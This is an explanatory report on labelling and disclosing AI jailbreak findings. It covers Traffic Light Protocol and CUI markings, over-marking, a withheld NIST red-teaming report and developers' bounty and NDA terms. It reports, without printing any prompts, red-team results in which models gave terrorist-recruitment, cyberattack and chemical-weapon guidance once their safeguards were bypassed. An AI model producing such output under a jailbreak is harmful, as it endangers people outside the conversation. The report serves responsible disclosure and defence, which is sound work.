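Security teams developed TLP so that they could share sensitive information without negotiating a contract every time. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, maintains the standard. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, version 2.0, officially has four labels, with AMBER+STRICT as a tighter form of AMBER. In practice a sender has five to choose from:

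| Label | With whom the recipient may share the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody. At a meeting, only the people present may have it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through channels that the public can reach |
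| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone, subject to ordinary copyright |

Senders can add their own restrictions, and recipients must get the sender's explicit permission to share more widely than the label allows.

TLP isn't legally binding, but it works because people who ignore the labels may not be sent anything sensitive again. FIRST makes the sender responsible for making sure that recipients understand the label and can follow it. The researcher should therefore ask a developer whether it will honour TLP:AMBER+STRICT before she attaches the prompt. TLP doesn't cover encryption or storage, so she has to ask separately if she wants the developer to keep the prompt off a shared drive.

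The *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), advises senders to decide who should have the information and then find the label that matches. A sender who instead picks the colour that sounds most serious might mark a report TLP:RED, and the developer's security lead who receives it could not then show it to the engineers responsible for the fix.

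FIRST's reasons for using RED and AMBER concern risks to the privacy, reputation or operations of the organisations involved. Those reasons suit a company that has suffered a break-in, but a jailbreak may do little harm to the developer's operations and a lot to people who have never dealt with the developer. The sender has to take those people into account, even though the definitions barely mention them.

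TLP:AMBER is awkward for an AI developer because it allows sharing with "clients". FIRST defines clients as those who receive cybersecurity services from the recipient, but a company that sells model access to thousands of businesses might think the word covers all its customers. TLP:AMBER+STRICT avoids this ambiguity by limiting sharing to the recipient's own organisation. The developer can still use the information to protect its customers, for example by adjusting its filters, without sending them the report.

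A company that receives a TLP:AMBER report may share it with clients it protects, but not with an outside firm that provides its own security. A developer that hires a contractor to test its safeguards would need the researcher's permission to share the report with the contractor, unless she had already added a caveat allowing it. CISA advises recipients to re-mark AMBER information as AMBER+STRICT when they pass it to clients. Otherwise each client could share it with its own clients, and the information would soon spread as widely as if it had been marked GREEN.

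A finding marked GREEN can spread further than the sender expects. If the sender does not define the community, recipients may assume it includes everyone in cybersecurity. A researcher who wants to warn only twenty people should name that group next to the label.

A researcher who shares a finding under the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) must put the TLP label in the header and footer of each page of a document, or directly before the information in a message. In conversation she has to say the label aloud, because CISA tells listeners to treat unlabelled remarks as TLP:CLEAR, which sets no limit on disclosure.

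### How US agencies treat TLP labels

An agency that receives a TLP-marked report must also follow its own laws and policies. To reassure researchers who worried about this, Coker (2024), then National Cyber Director, wrote in October 2024 that the government should respect the wishes of people who voluntarily share information in confidence. The accompanying guidance, the White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024), commits the government to following TLP markings on such cybersecurity information "when not in conflict with existing law or policy".

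In its 2022 guide, CISA lists the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 among the laws that TLP does not override. The act required agencies to share certain cyber threat information with each other. The CUI rules could also conflict with a TLP label. If a TLP:AMBER+STRICT report qualifies as CUI, the agency must give it a CUI marking before passing it on, and Part 2002 does not accept a TLP label as a substitute. The agency could still respect the sender's wishes by using DL ONLY.

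It is unclear how much authority the 2024 statement still has. It remains on the archived Biden White House website, and the Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn or renewed it. Agencies have practical reasons to keep following TLP, since researchers may stop sending them findings if they don't. But someone who needs a firm commitment should get one from the agency concerned before sending it the working prompt.

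### British and European labels

In Britain the word "classified" covers far more than it does in the United States. The government puts its information into three classifications, OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET, and most of its routine work is OFFICIAL. An American reader might think an OFFICIAL document is secret, even though it could be the minutes of an ordinary meeting.

British officials can mark an OFFICIAL document OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE if its loss or publication could do more damage than usual. The document stays in the OFFICIAL tier, but access is restricted to people who need to know. This marking is the nearest British equivalent to CUI. The main difference is that a US agency needs a law, regulation or government-wide policy behind the marking, while a British official mostly has to judge the possible harm.

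If the researcher sent her jailbreak to UK AISI, its copy would be government information and therefore at least OFFICIAL. The institute's staff might well treat the working prompt as OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. Neither label would stop her from publishing her own copy.

The European Commission is closer to the US in keeping "sensitive non-classified information" separate from classified information, whose lowest level is RESTREINT UE/EU RESTRICTED. Under the Commission's security rules (Decision 2015/443), this category covers information the Commission must protect because of a legal duty or because the information is sensitive, including personal data and professional secrets. Staff may release it only to people with a need to know. The Commission could therefore restrict disclosure of a dangerous jailbreak because it is sensitive, without needing a specific law about vulnerabilities.

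### When a finding concerns nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the main exception to the rule that private results are unclassified. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing special nuclear material such as plutonium, or using that material to produce energy. The definition excludes data that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

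Unlike other classified information, Restricted Data is secret without any official's decision, so people often call it "born secret". The Department of Energy, which administers these rules, has long held that they can cover work by private people with no government funding. The courts have never fully settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government obtained an order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

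Most chatbot answers about nuclear topics would raise no problem, because much of nuclear physics is public. The difficult case is a model that works out or assembles weapon-design details the government has never released. A tester may be unable to tell whether this has happened, because the guides that define the sensitive details are themselves partly classified.

Someone who suspects that a transcript contains Restricted Data should stop making copies and contact the Department of Energy before sending it to anyone, including the model's developer. Marking the transcript TLP:RED would not make sharing it lawful. The transcript would not qualify as CUI either, because Part 2002 excludes Restricted Data from CUI and requires agencies to keep the two in separate documents where possible.

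### Marking the jailbreak as independent work

Without a government contract, the researcher can use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) to label what she reports about her cyber jailbreak. She prepares a separate document for each audience because a single report would need the strictest label any part of it required.

| What she shares | Label and caveat | What the recipient may do next |
|---|---|---|
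| Reports to A and B, each with the prompt and that developer's own results | TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Forward the report to employees who need it to reproduce or fix the flaw. Ask her before giving it to a contractor, another developer or a government |
| Report to C, with the prompt and C's results | TLP:AMBER. "C may share this with companies that host its model. They must treat it as TLP:AMBER+STRICT." | Warn those companies so that they can add filters of their own. They may not pass it on |
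| A call in which she tells A's security lead which other developers have the flaw | TLP:RED, stated aloud | Keep the names to himself |
| A warning to a small group of researchers, without the prompt or the developers' names | TLP:GREEN. "Community: members of this group only." | Discuss it with other members, but not post it publicly |
| The account that she eventually publishes | TLP:CLEAR | Share it with anyone |

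Her caveat for C explicitly permits sharing with the companies that run copies of its model, because they may not count as C's "clients" under TLP. She could write a similar caveat for A if it relied on an outside firm to run its classifiers.

### Marking the same jailbreak as contract work

Suppose instead that a US agency uses all three models and hires her to test them. Her contract requires her to follow the CUI rules, and the agency has decided that working jailbreaks fall under ISVI. It has also approved a distribution list. The prompt and the success rates are exactly the same, but the top of her report now looks like this:

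> **CUI//ISVI//DL ONLY**
> Controlled by: [agency and office]
> Distribution list: the agency's testing team, the researcher, and developer A's safeguard team
> Decontrol on: 1 November 2027
> Contact: [name and telephone number]

Developer A's safeguard team can use the report to fix A's model and can discuss the report with the other people on the list. The team cannot forward it to A's sales department or to another developer. If the team has signed an agreement with the agency, these limits are binding by contract. Otherwise the agency can only urge the team to respect them.

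B and C have the same flaw in their models, but the researcher cannot warn them herself because they are not on the list. She has to ask the agency to add them. If she had been working independently, she could have contacted both that afternoon. The special handling ends on 1 November 2027, but she still needs to check the agency's rules and her contract before she publishes.

If she had found the jailbreak before signing the contract, her earlier notes would not become CUI just because the agency later paid for similar work. She should keep those notes separate and dated to show which results she produced for the government. She should also read the contract's confidentiality terms, which might cover things the CUI rules do not.

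## Over-marking and inconsistent handling

Over-marking is labelling information as more restricted than its content or the rules warrant. Suppose the agency that hired the researcher had stamped her whole jailbreak report FED ONLY instead of drawing up a distribution list. Developer A's engineers could not have read it, so A's model would have kept the flaw. Even the page on how she counted successes, which would not help an attacker, would have stayed inside the government.

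### Why people mark too much

The official who chooses the label has more reason to fear marking too little than too much. If he leaves a paragraph unmarked and it leaks, an inquiry may well trace the mistake to him, but if a hospital misses a warning because he marked it, probably nobody will ever make the connection. Even if he put the chance of a leak at 1 in 100, and the chance that the label keeps the warning from someone who needs it at 1 in 5, he would still have a reason to mark the paragraph, because he expects blame only for the leak. Marking it also takes him almost no effort, while other people have to store the document securely, ask permission to forward it or argue that the label is wrong.

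This explanation is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Some comes from *Information Sharing* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Of the 26 agencies GAO surveyed, 11 said they worried about whether other parties could protect sensitive unclassified information. GAO thought such worries could lead agencies to share less than they were able to.

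The CUI Task Force (2009), a group of officials from twelve agencies who reviewed the old labels for President Obama, blamed a tendency to over-protect information on a lack of effective training, oversight and accountability. This is consistent with the explanation that officials over-mark out of worry, since officials whom nobody trains or checks have only their own worries to guide them. The Task Force wanted agencies to consider how employees handled CUI when deciding on promotions, and to be able to punish repeated breaches of the policy. That could have deterred over-marking, but only if agencies punished it as readily as leaks.

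Companies have similar incentives to over-mark, and some of their own. A contractor may lose its contract for failing to protect CUI, but probably not for being too careful. A developer might also label a finding confidential because it is embarrassing. Part 2002, the federal regulation on CUI, forbids agencies to use the CUI marking to conceal embarrassing information, but it doesn't govern a company's "confidential" label on its own documents. Overly broad NDAs can also prevent outside testers from disclosing such findings.

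### What the extra labels cost

Restrictive labels slow repairs because someone has to check the rules before each new person can see the finding. The Department of Transportation told GAO that it took time to work out whether another department's handling rules were at least as strict as its own. A jailbreak that works on three companies' models might need several such checks, and attackers who already know it can use it in the meantime.

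People who do not understand a label may stop sharing the information it covers. The CUI Task Force described local officials who received federal information marked "sensitive" with no indication of how to handle it. They were often reluctant to pass it to police or first responders who might have needed it. An engineer at developer A who had never seen "CUI//ISVI" might likewise hesitate to forward the report to the team that runs the classifiers.

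Overuse can also make labels less effective as warnings. The Environmental Protection Agency listed "Draft" as one of its sensitive designations in GAO's survey, and some staff at the Department of Energy used "Copyrighted Information". Someone who sees labels on routine papers every day may stop paying attention to them, even when a document describes a working jailbreak. Neither GAO nor the Task Force measured this effect.

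Over-marking also hurts outsiders who want to check what an agency or developer claims. The Task Force found that people sometimes misread a label as sufficient reason to withhold a document from the public, Congress or the courts. It recommended making clear that CUI markings have no bearing on whether an agency must release a document under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. Outsiders may need very little information to make a useful check of an AI finding. If developer A announces that it has fixed the jailbreak, other researchers can judge the strength of its evidence from how many attempts it made and what it counted as a success, without seeing the prompt. They can't do this if A has marked those two facts confidential along with everything else.

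### Marking too little

Under-marking is the opposite error, and its damage can be harder to undo. The Department of Homeland Security told GAO that its state and local partners had occasionally posted sensitive material on public websites or otherwise compromised it. The researcher could make a similar mistake by attaching a full transcript to her TLP:GREEN warning. She might leave the prompt out of her text but include it in the transcript, along with working attack code. Members of the group could then share the transcript within their community, and she would lose control of it if anyone posted it publicly.

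The best argument for marking generously at first is that an agency can remove a label later but can't recall a prompt once it has been published online. Findings also often arrive before anyone has assessed them, when the cautious choice is to assume they are dangerous.

But the argument only works if somebody later lifts the label. In 2006, 18 of the 23 agencies that answered GAO's question had no policy for periodically reviewing how well they applied their labels. Only two set time limits, five years at the Postal Service and ten at the Department of Agriculture. At most other agencies, a label stayed until something prompted a review, such as a private citizen's request for the document, so a temporary precaution easily became permanent. The harm from a missed warning can also be irreversible if the attack happens before the label is lifted.

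### What the audits counted

GAO surveyed 26 agencies between May 2005 and February 2006, before the CUI program existed. They reported 56 different designations for sensitive but unclassified information, 16 of them from a single agency. At least 13 agencies used "For Official Use Only", with at least five definitions among them. Customs and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) could label information about the same drug-smuggling ring differently, and the DEA would require stricter protection for it.

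GAO also asked agencies who could apply the labels, and 13 of the 20 that answered let any employee apply at least one. At NASA, about 20,000 civil servants and 80,000 contract staff could mark information as sensitive. Twelve of 23 agencies had no policy on specialized training for the people who did the marking.

These figures show that agencies had many labels and few controls over their use. GAO relied on what agencies reported about their own policies and did not check a sample of marked documents, so the figures do not measure how many documents had the wrong label. GAO concluded only that the missing controls made both over-marking and under-marking more likely.

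Three years later, the CUI Task Force studied the same problem for 90 days, drawing on earlier reviews and meeting with federal agencies, local police, contractors and open-government groups. Its summary mentions more than 107 separate regimes, while the body of its report counts over 100 markings and at least 130 labelling or handling regimes. The appendix lists 117 markings, which is only "a partial listing", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Framework Proposed for “Sensitive” Govt Info*. The total depends on what counts as separate. These figures don't show that the number of labels had doubled since 2006, because GAO had counted only what its 26 agencies chose to report as designations.

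The Task Force's finding of over-protection was likewise a judgement based on consultations and previous studies, not on a measured error rate. It is still more credible than the same complaint from a campaign group, because it came from officials whose own agencies did the marking.

The 2010 order replaced this collection of labels with CUI. It was stricter than the Task Force's proposal in that it did not let an agency's own policy justify a marking.

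The Defense Department Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Implementation and Oversight of the Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) examined the department's guidance, training and oversight, and reviewed a sample of documents that its components and contractors had identified as containing CUI. Such a sample can reveal wrong or unnecessary markings, but not how much sensitive information nobody had identified as CUI, so it is a better test of over-marking than of under-marking.

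ClearanceJobs' *Inspector General Finds CUI Practices Lacking at DoD* (2023) summarises the audit's finding as "haphazard, inconsistent, and ineffective" implementation. The Senate Armed Services Committee had requested the audit out of concern that the department was using CUI to weaken oversight. According to ClearanceJobs, the Inspector General indirectly supported that concern but attributed the problems to bungling, not official malfeasance. The department and the National Archives disagreed on whether the legislative branch counted as "federal government officials", so an official who thought it didn't could have withheld a document from a Senate committee in good faith.

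In the same audit, DoD OIG recommended a process for finding CUI problems that recur across the department and telling its components how to fix them. The federal government's online record lists the recommendation as open.

ISOO's annual report to the President covers both classified information and CUI. In its coverage of the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States*, published in August 2025, ClearanceJobs described a "slow-burn rollout" of CUI. The Task Force had wanted the agencies that share terrorism information to finish the rollout by May 2013 and nearly all the others by May 2015, but ISOO was still issuing new instructions in 2026.

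The rules for contractors have taken even longer. The Task Force recommended a standard CUI clause for federal contracts in 2009, but procurement regulators did not propose one until January 2025. Under their proposal, an agency would use a standard form to tell each contractor what CUI the contract involves, which should reduce the temptation to mark everything just in case. Until a final version takes effect, contractors must follow each agency's own terms. The researcher should therefore ask her agency to list in writing which parts of her results it considers CUI before she starts testing.

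### How much of this applies to AI

None of these reviews dealt specifically with AI findings, and nobody appears to have published a count of mislabelled ones. It is reasonable to expect similar mistakes, because an agency that tests a chatbot uses the same CUI categories and banners as for any other system, and may well use the same staff. The error rate could be quite different, though, because AI testing teams are new and may include people who understand the findings well but don't know the marking rules well.

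Over-marking is probably more wasteful than usual for AI findings because the danger is often concentrated in a small part of the report. If a dangerous prompt takes up half a page of a twelve-page report, a banner that covers the whole report restricts a lot of harmless text.

AI findings also age quickly. The Task Force proposed that CUI expire after ten years unless someone specified another date or event. Ten years would be reasonable for a building's security plan but is far too long for most jailbreaks. Part 2002 has no such default, so a label without a date could last even longer.

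### The red-teaming report that stayed unpublished

In the closest AI case, the government reportedly withheld a report without putting any label on it. In October 2024, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and a government partner ran a two-day red-teaming exercise with about 40 researchers at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which draws on an investigation by Wired, describes the exercise as part of a testing program at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

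A year later, the organisers of the exercise described its design in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025). They chose the red-teamers from the 30 highest scorers among 457 participants in an online qualifying round. Two teams attacked products that four companies had submitted, and tried to produce failures in six categories of risk. They also judged whether NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI, AI 600-1, was useful for this sort of testing. Kennedy and colleagues refer to the government partner only as "undisclosed" and do not list the vulnerabilities.

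According to The Decoder, the teams found 139 new ways to get round the systems' safeguards. The targets included Meta's Llama model and Synthesia's software for making video avatars. Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers wrote to it in certain languages, and other systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks. The testers also found some of NIST's risk categories too vague to use. The figure of 139 is hard to interpret without the report, since it could cover anything from trivial lapses to universal jailbreaks.

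A participant's blog backs up parts of this account. In *Red Teaming 2*, the writer, who has a humanities PhD, describes talking to staff from NIST, CISA and the White House science office at the event, and breaking the models partly through rhetorical skill. A later post, *unofficial publication* (2025), confirms that the participants wrote a report on the vulnerabilities that was never released. The writer notes that this was in January 2025, when the presidency changed hands, and lets readers draw their own conclusions.

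The evidence about motive is weaker. Several people familiar with the matter told Wired that the report was withheld to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. One anonymous participant suspected that the reason was hostility to work on diversity, equity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government had turned its attention to weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST employee said publishing such studies had already been "very difficult" under President Biden, so the change of president may not be the whole explanation. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment. In July 2025, the new administration's AI action plan called for the same kind of testing but also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance.

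None of these accounts mentions CUI, TLP or any other marking, so the case is evidence that governments can suppress AI findings, but not that they over-mark them. A report marked as CUI has to identify the agency that controls it, and anyone who holds a copy can challenge the marking. An official who never approves publication does not have to give a reason or a date, and there is no marking to challenge, so stricter marking rules would not have led to this report's publication.

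The damage is much the same either way. Company representatives attended the exercise, so the four companies probably learned about their own flaws. But other developers whose models had similar weaknesses could not read the report, and neither could the many organisations that use NIST's guide and might have wanted to know which parts of it didn't work.

### Checks before a label goes on

Five checks would prevent much of the over-marking described above. The CUI rules already require some of them, while TLP and company labels mostly leave them to the sender.

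| Check | Under the CUI rules | With TLP or a company label |
|---|---|---|
| Name the authority for the label | An agency must have a law, regulation or government-wide policy behind it, but the banner on a Basic document can leave out the category | No authority needed. The sender can still give a reason |
| Mark each portion separately | Encouraged | Optional. The sender can also split the report into separate documents |
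| Set a date or event that ends the restriction | Required where feasible | Optional. The sender can add one as a caveat |
| Name who can lift it | The first page must identify the agency, though not a particular person | Under TLP, recipients need the sender's permission to share more widely. A company has to name someone itself |
| Allow a challenge | Required for people authorised to hold the information | No formal procedure under TLP. A company has to create its own |

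Executive Order 13526, which governs classified information, is stricter on two of these points. It requires officials to show which portions of a document are classified, so a tester's harmless paragraph can be easier to pick out in a SECRET report than in a CUI one. It also requires them to set a date or event for declassification, normally no more than ten years away if they cannot identify an earlier one.

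DoD OIG's *Summary of Reports and Testimonies Regarding DoD Cybersecurity* (2023) shows several of the checks in practice. Its cover names the controlling office, four CUI categories (including the one for vulnerabilities), the limits on distribution and a contact. Inside, a "(U)" marks individual paragraphs as unclassified and uncontrolled, so a reader can see that the statement of the report's objective is harmless. The block on the cover gives no date or event that would end the control.

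The researcher's agency could use the same approach for her contract report. It would mark the prompt, the transcripts and the passages that name vulnerable models as CUI, and leave her research question and counting method uncontrolled. The label would give the end date of 1 November 2027 and name an official who can lift it sooner. The agency should choose someone else to hear challenges, since people are often reluctant to rule that they were wrong.

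If the agency still stamped the whole report FED ONLY, she could ask it to remove that restriction and could formally challenge the CUI designation of the harmless pages. Developers B and C could do neither, because they would not know the report exists and only people authorised to hold it have the right to challenge its designation.

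## Reporting a finding to the developer

The independent researcher has a labelled report for each of the three developers and now needs someone at each company to read it. Most companies that build AI models have a channel for reporting security bugs, and some pay well for them, so she would probably have little trouble if she had found a way to steal customers' data. But she has found a jailbreak, which many of those channels don't accept, and the bounties that pay for jailbreaks usually require an NDA.

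### How many companies have a channel

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that make AI products, taken from product lists by the market analyst Gartner. For each company, they searched the main bounty platforms, the web, and the security.txt files in which websites list a contact for reporting flaws.

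They found no way to report a flaw to 96 of the companies (36%). Another 40% ran bounty programs, which pay for valid reports, and 16% ran disclosure programs, which publish rules for reporting but don't pay. The remaining 8% just gave an email address or similar contact. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among companies that build the underlying models, 48% mentioned AI and only 8% had no reporting channel.

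Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks, and only three accepted them. Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that hijacks someone else's AI system, was accepted in ten of fourteen mentions. The difference makes sense if a company thinks of security as protecting its customers, since prompt injection harms the customer, while a jailbreak is an attack by the customer.

These figures cover what companies had published by August 2025, not how they treated the reports they received. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had fixed a flaw that let attackers run code through prompt injection, even though its policy did not mention AI vulnerabilities. So more than 18% of companies may act on an AI report, but a researcher can't tell which ones from their policies.

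### Where she can send it

The simplest channel is a security or safety inbox. It accepts any kind of report and has few rules, but the company hasn't promised to answer, or not to take action against the sender. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, describes trying this channel in an AI Frontiers article he wrote with Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI. In October 2025, he emailed a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI (now SpaceXAI), with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. This was just one email, but few reports could deserve an answer more.

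A disclosure program is more predictable. The company publishes which products and flaws it accepts, what testers must not do (such as opening other customers' accounts), and sometimes how soon it will reply. Piao and colleagues found a commitment on response times in 65% of the policies that mentioned AI and 31% of those that didn't. Some companies promised a fix or a reply within a fixed period, such as 90 days, while others promised only to respond as soon as possible.

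Bounties work well for ordinary security bugs. In 2026, researchers at the start-up Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to help them break into OpenAI's systems under its bounty program. According to Rai's *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*, they got in through the software behind OpenAI's community forum and reached an employee's ChatGPT account and a private code repository. They proved their access by proposing a change to the code, left sensitive material alone and reported the flaws, which OpenAI fixed. In November, OpenAI raised its payments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). This is the clearest change to any of these programs since August, but it applies to security bugs, not jailbreaks.

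OpenAI also has a public bounty for safety problems that don't count as security bugs. It accepts attacks that hijack a user's AI agent, for example, if they work at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). Jailbreaks are out of scope. The company may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to "user harm" and has a clear, separate fix, but the researcher's jailbreak would mostly harm people who aren't users, and she doesn't know whether a clear fix exists.

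Feedback buttons inside the product are the least useful channel for her. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's, they could give a response a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but they got no acknowledgement and couldn't follow what happened next. A separate form for unlawful content warned that Google might take no action. Neither had a place to describe the method, so Google's staff could learn at most that one answer was bad, and might not realize that the same prompt would produce many others.

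Finally, she could report the finding through a third party. CERT/CC takes reports about any company's system and lets the reporter stay anonymous. It can contact several developers for her, though it can't force any of them to answer. Longpre and colleagues, who compared 12 reporting systems, found that AI researchers were even less aware of third-party coordinators than of the developers' own channels.

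### What the jailbreak programs require

The two largest known rewards for jailbreaks are for biology. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Researchers have to apply, and those accepted get free access to a copy of Anthropic's latest model, with its live classifiers, and permission to attack it.

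They must also sign an NDA. They may say that the program exists and that they take part in it, but they may not disclose any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without Anthropic's consent. The test questions, classifier details and information about the models are also confidential. Anthropic may use, share or publish whatever they submit, indefinitely.

OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into a permanent private program in July and doubled the reward to $50,000. Participants must still apply and sign an NDA. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) set five biology questions for the previous round. To win, a participant had to get answers to all five with one prompt, in a fresh chat, without triggering moderation. That round's NDA covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

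Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks, which opened in July 2026, is very different. Anyone can submit a report, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say no NDA applies. Researchers can publish once they coordinate the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. But the program pays nothing and covers only Fable 5.

| Program | Jailbreaks accepted | Reward | What the researcher may say |
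|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Universal, with detailed answers to set questions | Up to $35,000 | Nothing about the jailbreak without consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal, against a set challenge | $50,000 | An NDA applies. In the April round it covered all findings |
| Anthropic, cyber | Cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | None | She can tell other vendors, and publish after coordinating the timing |
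| OpenAI, public safety bounty | None as a rule | Occasional exceptions | Depends on the program's rules |
| Google, Meta and xAI | None in their disclosure programs, as of August 2026 | None | She has signed nothing, so no NDA binds her |

The last row follows Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Piao and colleagues class Google and Meta among the nine companies most supportive of AI vulnerability reports. This can be true alongside the last row, because a company can welcome reports of stolen model weights and leaked data while refusing jailbreaks. Longpre and colleagues noticed the same split at Google, whose AI bounty accepted three of its four categories of prompt attack and sent content violations elsewhere.

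Terms change quickly. OpenAI opened applications for the GPT-5.5 round in April and had replaced the program by July. A researcher should therefore save a copy of the terms on the day she submits.

### The dispute over NDAs

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object mainly that Anthropic's biology NDA has no end date. Embargoes under the older software convention lasted a few months, but a researcher who signs this NDA may have to stay quiet forever, even after a fix has removed the original reason for silence. The public then can't find out how often researchers break the safeguards or how long repairs take.

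Their second objection concerns jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. The NDAs don't clearly allow a researcher who has reported a jailbreak to one company to warn the others. If she asks the first company for permission and it refuses or doesn't reply, the others stay exposed.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also think the NDAs drive people away. Someone who won't sign has no safe way to report a biological jailbreak, so many post their work on X instead. The evidence for this is thin. They cite critical comments on the forum Hacker News, including one from a user who liked the subject but thought an NDA was "a lot to ask". Nobody appears to have counted how many capable researchers stay away because of the NDAs.

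The developers have good reasons for some confidentiality, although Anthropic's terms mention only the need to protect the program's confidentiality. The test questions would show a would-be poisoner what to ask, and someone who knows how the classifiers work can design a better attack on them. A jailbreak that has been fixed may also still work on an older model, on a rival's model, or on the same model after slight rewording.

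Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept much of this. They would keep full prompts and harmful outputs under an NDA but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. They also want researchers to have explicit permission to notify governments and other affected developers. The two sides therefore disagree less about keeping the prompt secret than about whether a researcher may ever say, "I found a universal jailbreak in this model in March, and the company fixed it in May."

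There is no obvious safety reason to forbid that sentence permanently, since an attacker would learn very little from it. The commercial reason is much clearer, because no company wants to advertise a broken safeguard. Anthropic can consent to disclosure. If it nearly always did so after a fix, the clause would do little harm, but Anthropic would also lose little by writing that practice into the terms.

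The objection about other vendors is also strong, though the developers have a partial answer. Several of them can pass on jailbreaks under the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement, so an NDA on the researcher doesn't necessarily keep the warning from other vendors. But it makes her rely on one company to warn its competitors, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share the reports they receive.

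The least convincing part of the case against the developers is Barton-Cooper and Gleave's suggestion that companies may ignore reports because a written record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence. They point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit liability for mass harm, although it later withdrew its support. This shows that OpenAI worries about liability, as most companies do, but it doesn't show that anyone left a jailbreak report unanswered for that reason, since an overloaded safety team would also leave reports unanswered.

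### Is a jailbreak a bug?

Google has a different reason for keeping jailbreaks out of its disclosure program. It says that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Piao and colleagues also quote Google as saying in its policy that a jailbreak affects only "a user's own session" and that preventing all jailbreaks may be infeasible. OpenAI has similarly argued that problems with a model's behaviour aren't separate bugs that engineers can fix directly.

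The point about the user's own session is reasonable when someone tricks a chatbot into swearing, but not for the researcher's jailbreak, which could harm hospitals and power companies that have never used the chatbot.

The claim that nobody can prevent every jailbreak is harder to dismiss, since UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. But the gap between models in FAR.AI's tests suggests that developers can make jailbreaks much rarer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. A company that wants those examples has to let people send them in.

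Google's argument is strongest against paying for each jailbreak. If small variations on one trick all count as new, a company could pay for the same weakness indefinitely and spend most of its time sorting reports. That is a reason to pay only for serious or unfamiliar techniques, or not to pay at all, but it doesn't justify making a thumbs-down button the only way to report a finding. Anthropic's unpaid cyber channel may be a cheap alternative, although it is too new for anyone to know how well it works.

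Meta also says it turns away some AI reports because testers can't reproduce them consistently. The researcher's result on B's model has this problem, since any one attempt is more likely to fail than to succeed. B can still repeat the 50 attempts and check whether about 22 succeed. Reproducing an AI finding often means reproducing a success rate, and a form designed for software bugs may have no field for one.

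### Safe harbor

The researcher has probably already broken two companies' rules. Developers' usage policies generally forbid attempts to get harmful output, so A and B could close her accounts or even threaten to sue. A safe harbor is a company's promise not to take legal action against good-faith testers or act against their accounts. Piao and colleagues found safe harbor clauses in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI risks, compared with 18% of the others.

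But a safe harbor normally protects only the testing that a program allows. If B excludes jailbreaks from its program, its safe harbor may not cover her, even though she is trying to help. A's promise wouldn't bind B either. She ran C's model on her own computer, so she has no account to lose there, but she should still check the licence.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and a group of security, legal and AI researchers, proposes that developers run disclosure programs that accept a broad range of flaws, with equally broad safe harbors. In exchange, researchers would follow standard rules of engagement and submit standard flaw reports. The paper also calls for shared infrastructure to send each report to everyone affected. The breadth matters most for someone in the researcher's position, because a narrow safe harbor leaves out people who find unfamiliar problems.

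Independent evaluators have begun to put some pressure on developers. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, published in August 2026, promises developers advance notice of serious security flaws, including universal jailbreaks, but Transluce may withhold this notice from a company that offers no reasonable safe harbor or has a pattern of retaliating against researchers. This gives companies a reason to treat testers well, but if a company doesn't, its users could be harmed when a flaw becomes public before the company can act. Transluce may also withhold details that would mainly help attackers, which limits the harm.

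### Proposals for better channels

In *From bugs to bypasses*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) set out principles for programs that take reports of safeguard bypasses, whether or not they pay for them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary, a developer should define the scope clearly so that participants know what counts as success. It should review its own safeguards and deal with the first weaknesses before it invites the public in. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique ID and providing tools to copy and share them.

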